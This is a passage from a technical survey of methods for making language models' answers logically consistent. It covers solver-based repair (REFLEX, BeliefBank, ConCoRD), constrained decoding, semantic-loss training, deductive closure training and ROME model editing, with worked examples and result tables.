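The repair with the lowest total penalty rejects "Spiders give live birth", the option the model was more confident in. Flipping either of two other statements carries a smaller penalty but leaves a rule broken. REFLEX then answers "giraffe".

The last column gives each outcome's weight, e<sup>−cost</sup>. An outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all possible outcomes, so the outcome with the lowest total cost is the most probable. At one point the paper describes the goal as the "minimum overall weight", but under its own formulas the goal is the minimum cost and therefore the maximum weight.

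The result depends on the model labeling the statement "spiders do not give live birth" as true. If it had labeled the statement false with a confidence of 0.70, ruling out the spider would take two flips and incur a penalty of 1.60, while accepting both animals would incur a penalty of only 1.00. REFLEX would then give both answers and receive half a point.

Because most of the raw confidences lie close to 0 or 1, the real system converts a confidence *c* in a statement to e<sup>9(*c*−1)</sup>, which turns 0.99 into 0.91, 0.90 into 0.41 and 0.80 into 0.17. An answer with confidence very close to 1 is therefore much harder to overturn than one with somewhat lower confidence. This helps if such high confidence is a good sign of truth, but makes the results worse if the model is confidently wrong.

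### More consistent answers, but hardly more correct ones

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Number | Consistency: model alone | Consistency: REFLEX | Accuracy: model alone | Accuracy: REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

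The changes in accuracy amount to about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8% on the practice questions the researchers used to tune the system's settings, but most of that gain did not carry over to new questions.

Much of the improvement in consistency came from the simplest rule, which links a statement to its negation. Removing rules of this kind lowered consistency on the practice questions from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the rules that the model had generated lowered it only to 93.8%.

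Accuracy stayed flat because the solver corrected some answers and spoiled others. One question asks which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the expected answer is mountain glaciers. Entailer correctly denied that river deltas could. But it gave equally high confidence to two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together they imply that river deltas could always provide fresh water. Reversing the correct belief carried a smaller penalty than reversing either false one, so REFLEX reversed it, leaving three false beliefs that were consistent with each other.

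The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong on EntailmentBank and estimated how often each cause of error occurred. Some errors had more than one cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | The graph about organs a person cannot live without lacked the rule that one lung is enough |
| False belief that the solver left in place | 30% | River deltas |
| Bad rule | 10% | Some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a movement, so some don't mind not breathing for an hour |
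| Ambiguous statement | 10% | Glaciers cannot "always" provide water, because they will not always exist |
| Several valid answers | 10% | Both oxygen and water could fill a beach ball |

No solver could have avoided the first two kinds of error with the information it had. If a rule is missing, nothing in the graph conflicts with the wrong answer. If a false belief is stronger than the evidence against it, keeping it gives the smallest total penalty.

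REFLEX gives readable explanations of how it reached its answers. Kassner and colleagues call these explanations faithful, but only to the system as a whole. The frozen model would still classify "spiders give live birth" as true, so it is unclear whether the repaired answer expresses a belief of the model or of the whole system.

### Where the constraints come from

Two systems from 2022 obtained their constraints in other ways. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, which gets them from a second model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The first model generates several answers to each question with probabilities, the second compares the answers in pairs, and a MaxSAT solver picks the best combination.

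In the paper's example, the first model gives Tbilisi the highest probability as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia, and the second model detects a conflict between the two answers. ConCoRD gives each answer with probability *p* a score of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the scores together, and multiplies the result by one minus the second model's confidence for each relation the combination breaks. Suppose the first model gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 for Georgia, and the second model is 90% confident of the conflict. Answering Tbilisi for both countries scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35, while answering Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia scores 0.67 × 9 ≈ 6. The solver therefore changes the first answer to Kabul.

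On BeliefBank's statements, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The starting scores differ from those in the BeliefBank study, so only the changes within each study are comparable. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the second model's judgments with BeliefBank's hand-collected constraints, consistency rose further, to 93.4%, but F1 fell to 86.2%. ConCoRD ignores relations in which the second model has little confidence, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this filtering may work better than applying rules rigidly.

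Entailments can also lead the solver to reject a true belief. If a belief entails twenty statements and the model wrongly labels a few of them false, the solver may get the best score by rejecting the belief, even though the model labels all the others true. ConCoRD reduces this risk by scoring an entailment higher when the solver accepts both the belief and its consequence than when the entailment holds only because the solver rejects the belief.

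ConCoRD's results on images are better evidence that repair can improve accuracy, because the answer key did not come from the rules. Each picture had a set of related questions, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?". Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another.

Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022) observed in *Maieutic Prompting* that a model's explanations are often wrong and contradict each other. Their method prompts GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to explain an answer and then to explain the explanations. A separate model classifies how the resulting statements are related, and a solver finds the answer that fits them best. This was more accurate than both step-by-step prompting and a majority vote over several attempts. Unlike REFLEX, however, the method doesn't check whether GPT-3 accepts the rules implied by its explanations,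 and it can't handle a conclusion that needs two premises together.

| System | Source of the constraints | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People, using a common-sense database | F1 rose from 69.3% to 86.6% |
| ConCoRD | A separate model that compares pairs of answers | F1 rose from 83.1% to 91.4% on BeliefBank's statements; gains of 2 to 5 points on images |
| Maieutic prompting | The model's explanations, compared by a separate model | Higher than two other prompting methods |
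| REFLEX | The model itself | Between −0.2 and +1.0 points |

Accuracy rose clearly in the three systems that drew on something outside the model. That fits the river-delta failure, in which the false beliefs and the rule connecting them came from the same source. But the type of question may matter as much. A model that answers "yes" too often does worse on separate true-or-false questions than on multiple choice, where the unrepaired model picks the option it is most confident about. REFLEX was tested on multiple choice, so it had fewer easy errors to correct. No study has tested all four sources on the same questions.

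### Newer models

All of these results come from models that are now very old, but newer models still contradict themselves. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on relations among 11 to 51 objects. None was completely consistent, not even the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. The paper's repair methods recovered the correct relations when errors were sparse. Wrong answers are harder to identify when there are many of them, because they can support each other.

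*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) is the closest recent successor to REFLEX. A model reads a case file, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and answers roughly five related questions. For each question, it decides whether a claim follows from the file, contradicts it, or is unknown. After each answer, the model translates it into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether it is consistent with the file and the earlier answers. If it isn't, the solver returns a group of conflicting answers, and the model proposes a repair.

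The table shows accuracy on single questions and the share of question sets without a contradiction.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: consistent sets | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | gpt-oss-120b: consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 78% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 82% | 56% |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 84% | 60% |
| Solver check, with "unknown" for conflicts | 82% | 88% | 80% | 85% |
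| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 83% | 92% |

Repair had a large effect on consistency but a small one on accuracy. Repair was one point more accurate than step-by-step reasoning and one point less accurate than voting. The three other models in the full test showed the same pattern. Voting took much longer, though, and still left contradictions in more than a third of the sets.

These conditions also favored the solver because the case file was correct by definition, so any answer that conflicted with it had to be wrong. REFLEX had no information that was guaranteed to be correct. The exact figures should also be read with caution, because in a lighter test in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy started at 68%, not 80%, and ended at 71%.

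He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) repair sets of claims taken from documents without writing down constraints. Their method, described in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, the revised version of their paper on finding minimal inconsistent sets, can catch conflicts that pairwise comparisons like ConCoRD's miss. On retrieved passages that supported conflicting answers, it raised DeepSeek-v4-Pro's F1 score from 86.1% to 90.4%, compared with asking the model directly which passages to keep, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 88.2% to 87.0%. He et al. suggest weighting claims by reliability as an extension, which would bring back the kind of penalties that BeliefBank used.

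Other successors replaced the solver's objective. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expands a statement into a tree of related claims, much as REFLEX does, but calculates how probable the statement is instead of picking one set of labels. Unlike a true-or-false label, a probability can show that the evidence is nearly balanced. The method improved the detection of false statements by 3% to 9% over earlier methods.

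*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) maximizes coherence alone. A language model extracts propositions from an argument and rates how well each related pair fits together, from −1 to 1. A program then divides the propositions into an accepted and a rejected group to match these ratings as closely as possible. The coherence score depends only on how the propositions are divided, so it stays the same if the program swaps the groups and accepts everything it had rejected. Something besides coherence has to indicate which group is true, such as the confidences in BeliefBank or the case file in Salla and colleagues' test.

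### Which classical features survive

All the systems that penalize every flipped answer keep the AGM aim of minimal change, which is to give up no more than necessary. They use the model's confidence in place of entrenchment, although penalties add up and entrenchment does not. BeliefBank and REFLEX also drop the success postulate, since a new answer has no priority and the solver may reject it. Salla and colleagues favor the older answers. Their program first tries to change the latest answer and retracts earlier ones only if that fails, which keeps a conversation stable but can preserve an early mistake.

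BeliefBank and REFLEX label every statement true or false, so they mostly lack contraction, which means giving up a belief without accepting its negation. Doyle's OUT label allowed contraction, and Salla and colleagues restore it with the answer "unknown".

Some systems let a person's correction outrank the model's beliefs, like the protected core in screened revision. *Verifiable, Debuggable, and Repairable Commonsense Logical Reasoning via LLM-based Theory Resolution* (Toroghi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that its reasoner always gives a repaired rule precedence over the flawed one. BeliefBank and REFLEX offer no such guarantee for ordinary beliefs, because enough conflicting evidence can outweigh any belief with a finite weight.

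REFLEX does worst at keeping lasting justifications. The rules in its graph look like Doyle's justifications but work differently. If somebody showed that a giraffe is not a mammal, Doyle's system would withdraw "giraffes give live birth" unless it had another reason to believe it. REFLEX would keep the statement, because the rule would no longer apply and the model's confidence of 0.80 would still count in the statement's favor.

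BeliefBank keeps its answers from one question to the next. After each batch, it reruns the solver on all the model's original answers, so it can restore a belief it rejected earlier if later answers support it. REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, and Kassner and colleagues leave a permanent graph to future work. REFLEX could therefore reject "spiders give live birth" when answering one question and rely on it in the next.

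## Logical constraints in decoding and training

The solvers in BeliefBank and REFLEX correct a model's answers after it has given them. Researchers have also applied logical constraints earlier, either in decoding, when the model chooses the tokens of a text one by one, or in training, where the constraints change the model's weights. Constrained decoding can guarantee that a single text obeys a rule, while training can affect the answers to many separate questions but can't guarantee that they obey the rule.

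### Masks and clauses

The simplest form of constrained decoding is a mask. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens would break the constraint, sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 again. If the output has to be a database query, for example, the program removes every token that the query language's grammar doesn't allow at that point.

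Masks work well for banning words, but requiring a word is harder because it could appear anywhere in the text, so no single token breaks the rule until the text ends. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) handles both kinds of constraint. A user writes a list of clauses, each giving one or more alternatives, such as "the text contains 'steak' or 'beef'", and every clause must hold by the end. The program tracks the state of each clause as the text grows.

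| State of the clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Not satisfied yet | "Contains 'steak' or 'beef'", and neither word has appeared |
| Satisfied for good | The same clause after "beef" has appeared |
| Satisfied so far | "Does not contain 'pork'", and "pork" has not appeared |
| Broken for good | The same clause after "pork" has appeared |

The program uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps only the best few at each step. It first discards any text that has permanently violated a clause. It then groups the rest by which clauses they have permanently satisfied and keeps the best texts from each group. Without the groups, fluent texts that had satisfied only the easy clauses would displace those that had already satisfied a difficult one.

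Lu and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model writes a sentence from a set of concepts, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, included 82.2% of the concepts after fine-tuning on the task, and 97.7% when it also used NeuroLogic. Without fine-tuning, NeuroLogic raised the figure from 8.3% to 96.0%. However, the clauses only concern words, so "The dog refused to catch the frisbee" satisfies the clauses for *dog*, *catch* and *frisbee* as well as a sentence with the opposite meaning does.

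### How masking distorts the output

A mask also changes which valid texts the model tends to produce. Suppose the model starts a text with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. Only 1% of A's continuations satisfy the constraint, compared with 90% of B's.

One way to get the right probabilities is to sample many texts from the model without a mask and discard the invalid ones. Statisticians call this conditioning on the constraint. Out of 1,000 texts, 900 start with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 start with B, of which 90 are valid. So 9 of the 99 valid texts, or about 9%, start with A.

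With a mask, A keeps its probability of 90%, because some valid text starts with it. Once the model has written A, the mask forces it into one of the few valid continuations, even though the model gave them very low probabilities. The result always satisfies the constraint, but it starts with A 90% of the time, when A should have been rare.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a model continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. With a mask, one continuation got stuck at "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but every natural way to finish the word broke the limit.

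Beam search reduces this problem but introduces a bias toward short texts, because it looks for the single most probable one. With a wide search, the model continued "The Fed says" with just "no", a continuation with a probability of only about 1 in 125,000. Any particular longer continuation is even less probable, because the probability of longer continuations is divided among an enormous number of possible wordings.

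### Estimating whether a text can still succeed

Discarding invalid texts gives the right probabilities but can take a very long time. In the example with A and B, about one text in ten is valid. If only one in a million were, the model would have to write a million texts on average to get a valid one. A program could avoid this by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that a text containing it will end up valid. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, which is the correct proportion. But calculating those chances exactly usually requires considering every possible continuation.

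Sequential Monte Carlo estimates them instead. The program works on several partial texts at once and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each text by a token, using a mask.
2. It multiplies the text's weight by the total probability that the mask left in place. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of only 0.01, the weight falls to a hundredth of what it was.
3. It draws a new set of texts in proportion to their weights, so promising texts are copied and unpromising ones disappear.

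Suppose there are ten partial texts, nine starting with A and one with B, and the next token determines whether a text is valid. After that token, the nine A texts have a combined weight of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the B text has a weight of 0.9. A's share of the total weight is 0.09/0.99, or about 9%, which is correct. The method is still an approximation. With ten texts, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and then there is no B text to copy. Using more texts makes this less likely but takes more computing time.

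In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing the finished lines of a program to see whether they cause an error. They tested the method with Meta's Llama models. The scores below are the share of correct answers, except for molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 on how much they resemble a drug.

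| Task | No constraint | Grammar mask | Sequential Monte Carlo with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Data-science programs | 21.3% | Not used | 40.7% |
| Database queries | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Correcting the distortion accounts for only a small part of these gains. It raised the grammar mask's score on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% and made no significant difference on plans. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort formal languages less than ordinary prose. The largest gains came from extra checks that supplied evidence about the right answer that the model lacked. For plans, the program simulated a plan known to be correct and checked whether that plan reached the goal the model had written.

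### Why separate answers can still conflict

Constraining the words of one text does not make a model's answers to separate questions consistent. Suppose a user asks a model whether a daffodil is a flower and, in another conversation, whether a daffodil is mortal. A mask can restrict each answer to "yes" or "no". If the model answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, the two answers conflict, since every flower is mortal. The mask allows both because the program checks each text separately.

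The questions could go into a single prompt, with a rule that forbids this combination. But then the distortion returns. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for *flower* and 0.3 for *mortal*, and neither answer influences the other. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Yes |
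| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Yes |

When the *flower* question comes first, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and the mask then forces a "yes" to *mortal*. When the *mortal* question comes first, the model answers "no" 70% of the time, and the mask then forces a "no" to *flower*. In that order, the model classifies a daffodil as a flower only 24% of the time. Conditioning on the rule instead gives a probability of 0.24/0.44, or about 55%, in either order.

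When a model has a short, fixed list of yes-or-no outputs, a program can enforce logical constraints on them exactly. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a semantic probabilistic layer, which sets the probability of every forbidden combination of outputs to zero and rescales the others. They apply it to classifiers, such as one that decides from an image of the road whether a car can move forward. A chatbot's users can ask anything in any order, so nobody can list its outputs in advance. Making its answers agree across conversations requires either a stored record of earlier answers, as in BeliefBank, or a change to the model itself.

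### The semantic loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how bad the model's outputs are. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined a loss for breaking a logical rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

L(α, *p*) = −ln Σ<sub>*x* ⊨ α</sub> Π<sub>*i*: *x*<sub>*i*</sub> true</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> Π<sub>*i*: *x*<sub>*i*</sub> false</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

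Here α is the rule, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gives to statement *i*, and *x* ranges over the combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule. Each product is the probability of one such combination. For the daffodil, the probabilities of the three permitted combinations add up to 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82. If the model were certain of any permitted combination, the loss would be zero.

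There are two ways to reduce the loss. Lowering *flower* from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the probability that the rule holds to 0.79 and cuts the loss to 0.24. Raising *mortal* from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the probability to 0.84 and cuts the loss to 0.17. Training tends to do some of both, since small changes to either have similar effects. For the daffodil, only raising *mortal* is right. But a model might also give 0.8 to "an albatross is a fish" and 0.3 to "an albatross has gills". The formula can't distinguish this case from the daffodil because the probabilities and the loss are the same, but here raising the second probability makes the model more wrong.

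The loss depends only on a rule's meaning, so logically equivalent ways of writing the rule give the same loss. Xu and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, no other formula satisfies this requirement and a few similar ones.

Their experiments show that such a loss can improve accuracy when few examples have labels. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from 100 labeled images and many unlabeled ones, with the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. The rule rewards the network for putting most of its probability on one digit, and the labeled images determine which digit that should be. Adding the rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images had labels, it made almost no difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it).

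The loss is hard to compute for language models. A rule about 30 statements can have a billion combinations, though a program can often convert the rule into a compact diagram that gives the sum without listing them. This is not enough for free text, because the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that even the probability of a single simple condition is then intractable in general. Their approximation has the model write one text and uses only variations close to it, treating the choice at each position as independent of the others. With a rule that banned a list of toxic words, the approximation made a model's writing much less toxic with almost no loss of fluency.

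### LoCo-LM: training on facts and rules

Treating each belief as a one-word answer can avoid this difficulty in language models. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, use the probability of "yes" for each question, as in the daffodil example, to compute the semantic loss. They call the resulting models logically consistent language models (LoCo-LMs).

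Calanzone and colleagues noticed that the loss could make a model less accurate, because denying a rule's first statement satisfies the rule as well as accepting its second, so they add known facts to the rules. If the training data state that a daffodil is a flower, the constraint becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". This holds only if both statements are true. The loss is now −ln 0.24, or about 1.43, and lowering the probability of *flower* increases it. The constraint now requires the correct answer to both questions as well as consistency.

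The training data were facts from BeliefBank about seven things (an albatross, a computer, an ant, an adder, an ape, a cypress and a daffodil) and general rules such as "if something is a bird, it can fly". Training used facts that appear as conditions of a rule and left out those that appear only as conclusions. The test covered 12,636 facts about 85 other animals and plants. The table shows the results for Macaw, the model from the BeliefBank experiments, reported in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025). Consistency is defined as in the BeliefBank study.

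| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD, which uses a solver | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo-LM | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed because about 90% of the facts in the data are false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The semantic loss prevented this by requiring the model to accept the conclusions of its true beliefs. When ordinary fine-tuning used a random tenth of all the facts, including conclusions, its F1 rose to 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 of a LoCo-LM trained on the same sample. The rules therefore helped most when the facts themselves were missing from the training data.

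The 85 test subjects were new, but many resembled subjects in the training data, and the general rules were the same. Training on facts about the albatross could therefore improve a model's answers about the penguin and the eagle even if the model can't reason from rules.

### When training for one rule breaks another

The results for Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, were less favorable. Calanzone and colleagues trained one version on implications, one on negation (exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true), and one on both.

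| Model | Accuracy (F1) | Consistent on implications | Consistent on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| No training, examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications has the best accuracy and almost perfect consistency on the rules it was trained for, but it gives a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. A model could get these scores by ignoring the word "not", or by saying "yes" to nearly every statement if most of the scored facts were true. Saying "yes" to everything never breaks an implication, because an implication fails only when the model denies the conclusion.

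The same doubt affects the test of transfer to EntailmentBank, a collection of science statements linked by implications. The model trained on implications was 98% consistent on chains of up to five steps, while the untrained model fell from 87% on one step to 63% on five. However, every statement in this test is true, and the trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements, "no" to none, and neither to the rest. The model trained on both kinds of rule did sometimes say "no", but it was only about 69% consistent. That is worse than the untrained model on short chains and better on long ones.

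Training on negation alone did not improve accuracy. F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.22 in the results table, although the paper's text describes an increase. The gain in consistency was also narrower than the average suggests. The model was consistent on negation in 92% and 100% of cases with the answer pairs used in training, "true"/"false" and "yes"/"no", but in only 1% and 0% of cases with "correct"/"incorrect" and "right"/"wrong". If training had changed the model's beliefs, the improvement should not have depended on the answer words.

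Training on both kinds of rule worked much better. Consistency on negation was between 76% and 91% in all four formats, and F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the untrained model with examples in its prompt. Llama 3.1, a newer model, improved by similar amounts. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.73 and its consistency on negation from 42% to 80%. Each single-rule version failed on a rule it had not been trained on, so a model trained on both may also fail on a third kind. Calanzone and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on facts about six categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on subtypes. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but consistency on reversed implications (if a thing is not mortal, it is not a flower) fell from 84% to 59%.

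LoCo-LMs need no solver after training. They answered the BeliefBank questions in about 40 minutes, compared with an hour for ConCoRD. Unlike a solver, a LoCo-LM cannot guarantee that a set of answers is consistent, but what it has learned applies in every conversation.

### Deductive closure training

LoCo-LM needs people to supply the rules. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) instead has the model generate and label related statements, much as REFLEX does, and then trains the model on the result. The goal is a model whose beliefs form a consistent belief set in the AGM sense.

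The method starts from a seed statement, which may come from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes statements that follow from the seed and statements that contradict it, and estimates how likely each is to be true. A program then finds the most probable set of true and false labels that is consistent with these relations. The model is then fine-tuned on the statements labeled true. When the task is fact-checking, it also learns to answer "false" to the others.

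Take the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", with invented probabilities:

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Country music originated in the United Kingdom | Seed | 0.6 |
| The United Kingdom is famous for country music | Follows from it | 0.3 |
| Country music originated in the United States | Contradicts it | 0.9 |

If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the other two are unrestricted, and the most probable combination gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The program therefore rejects the seed, although the model gave it a probability of 0.6, and trains the model on the American origin. This is weighted MaxSAT with rules that the solver cannot break.

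Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. In the main experiment, the model generated all the seeds.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds the model considers true | 80.0% |
| Adding implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
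| Adding them with the consistency step | 83.5% |

When the training includes generated implications and contradictions, accuracy is six points lower without the consistency step. But most of the total gain came from training the model on its own confident statements, without any logic. The remaining 3.5 points are within the variation between repeated runs.

A second test measured coherence directly, using 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The share of pairs in which the model labeled both claims false is not reported but can be calculated from the other figures.

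| Method | Both labeled true | Both labeled false | Both labeled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Seeds and contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Seeds, contradictions and implications | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Training on contradictions cut the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims from 20.4% to 12.0%, but accuracy did not improve. The model had started to reject both claims where it used to accept both. Rejecting both is often consistent because both can be false, as they would be if Zendaya had been raised in France, but it is no more accurate than accepting both. The contradictions probably caused this shift by adding training examples whose answer is "false".

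Akyürek and colleagues also compared training with a solver that corrects the same model's answers without changing the model. Both had access to the test claims but not their labels. The solver reached 77.7% accuracy and the best version of the training 85.5%. The logic again contributed little, since training only on claims related to the test reached 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3% unless the model also checked that each one followed from or contradicted its seed. A model that misjudges what follows from what can lose accuracy by reasoning from its own statements.

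They also proved that the method improves accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the model answers seed questions correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, and seeing a correct answer to a related question makes it at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to answer a new question correctly, for example 63% of the time instead of 50%. The help from correct seeds then outweighs the harm from wrong ones. But the proof covers a simplified version of the method without the consistency step, so it does not depend on coherence. It shows why training on self-generated text can help, provided most of that text is right.

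When the seeds are new facts, the program treats them as true and trains the model on what follows from them. In one test, the model learned facts such as the name of an actress's mother, Karen Lawrence, and then had to answer reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. It answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after deductive closure training, while accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For two other kinds of fact, accuracy on reversed questions reached only 10.7% and 15.7%.

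Another test used invented facts and asked questions that required combining them with other knowledge. Answers counted as correct if they were consistent with the invented facts, so a higher score means that the model more often answered as if those facts were true. With ten new facts, the best version of the method scored 41.7%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 facts, the scores were 15.4% and 4.1%. Akyürek and colleagues warn that somebody could use the method to train a model on consistent misinformation, and that it may reinforce a model's existing errors.

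### Rules written by a language model

Both approaches depend on correct rules, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect ones can damage a model's consistency and fluency. Experts have usually written these rules by hand. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can write them when given a description in ordinary language and a list of the variables to use. The best models often produced formulas similar to those of experts, but the quality depended on how detailed the description was.

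A wrong formula may allow combinations that it should forbid, forbid combinations that are possible, or do both. In a semantic probabilistic layer, a forbidden combination has a probability of exactly zero, so if the formula forbids a correct answer, the classifier can never give it, however clear the evidence. With the semantic loss, the same mistake only pushes the model away from the correct answer during training, and correct examples can still push it back.

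## Model editing and its side effects

LoCo-LMs and deductive closure training change a model's answers to many questions at once, whereas model editing aims to change its answer about one particular fact by adjusting the weights. Developers might edit a model when a country gets a new prime minister, or when the model has memorized private information, because retraining the whole model is slow and expensive. Hase and colleagues argue that editing is a form of belief revision. The edited model should accept the new fact, adjust the beliefs that depend on it and keep the rest. Editing methods, however, operate on numbers, without information about which beliefs follow from which others.

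### How ROME changes a fact

Editing research usually breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model stores such facts, they first disturbed the numbers that represent the subject's name until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most important activations were in the model's middle layers, in components called MLP modules.

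Each of these modules contains a table of weights, the matrix *W*, which turns one list of numbers into another. ROME treats the matrix as a memory. The input, or key, represents the subject, and the output, or value, carries what the model knows about it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model, gives a clear account of the procedure. To move the Space Needle to London, a program does the following:

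1. It records the key *k* that the matrix receives at the last token of "Space Needle".
2. It searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "London" when the matrix outputs it. During the search, the program also samples other inputs whose outputs should stay the same, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains.
3. It adds a matrix Δ to the old weights so that (*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*.

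The added matrix is the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) sets out, and mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank one. It can be written as

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*) *u*<sup>T</sup> / (*u*<sup>T</sup>*k*)

The column, *v* − *Wk*, is the difference between the new value and the old one. The row, *u*<sup>T</sup>, determines which other subjects the edit affects. For a subject with key *k*′, the edit changes the output by (*u*<sup>T</sup>*k*′ / *u*<sup>T</sup>*k*) times that difference.

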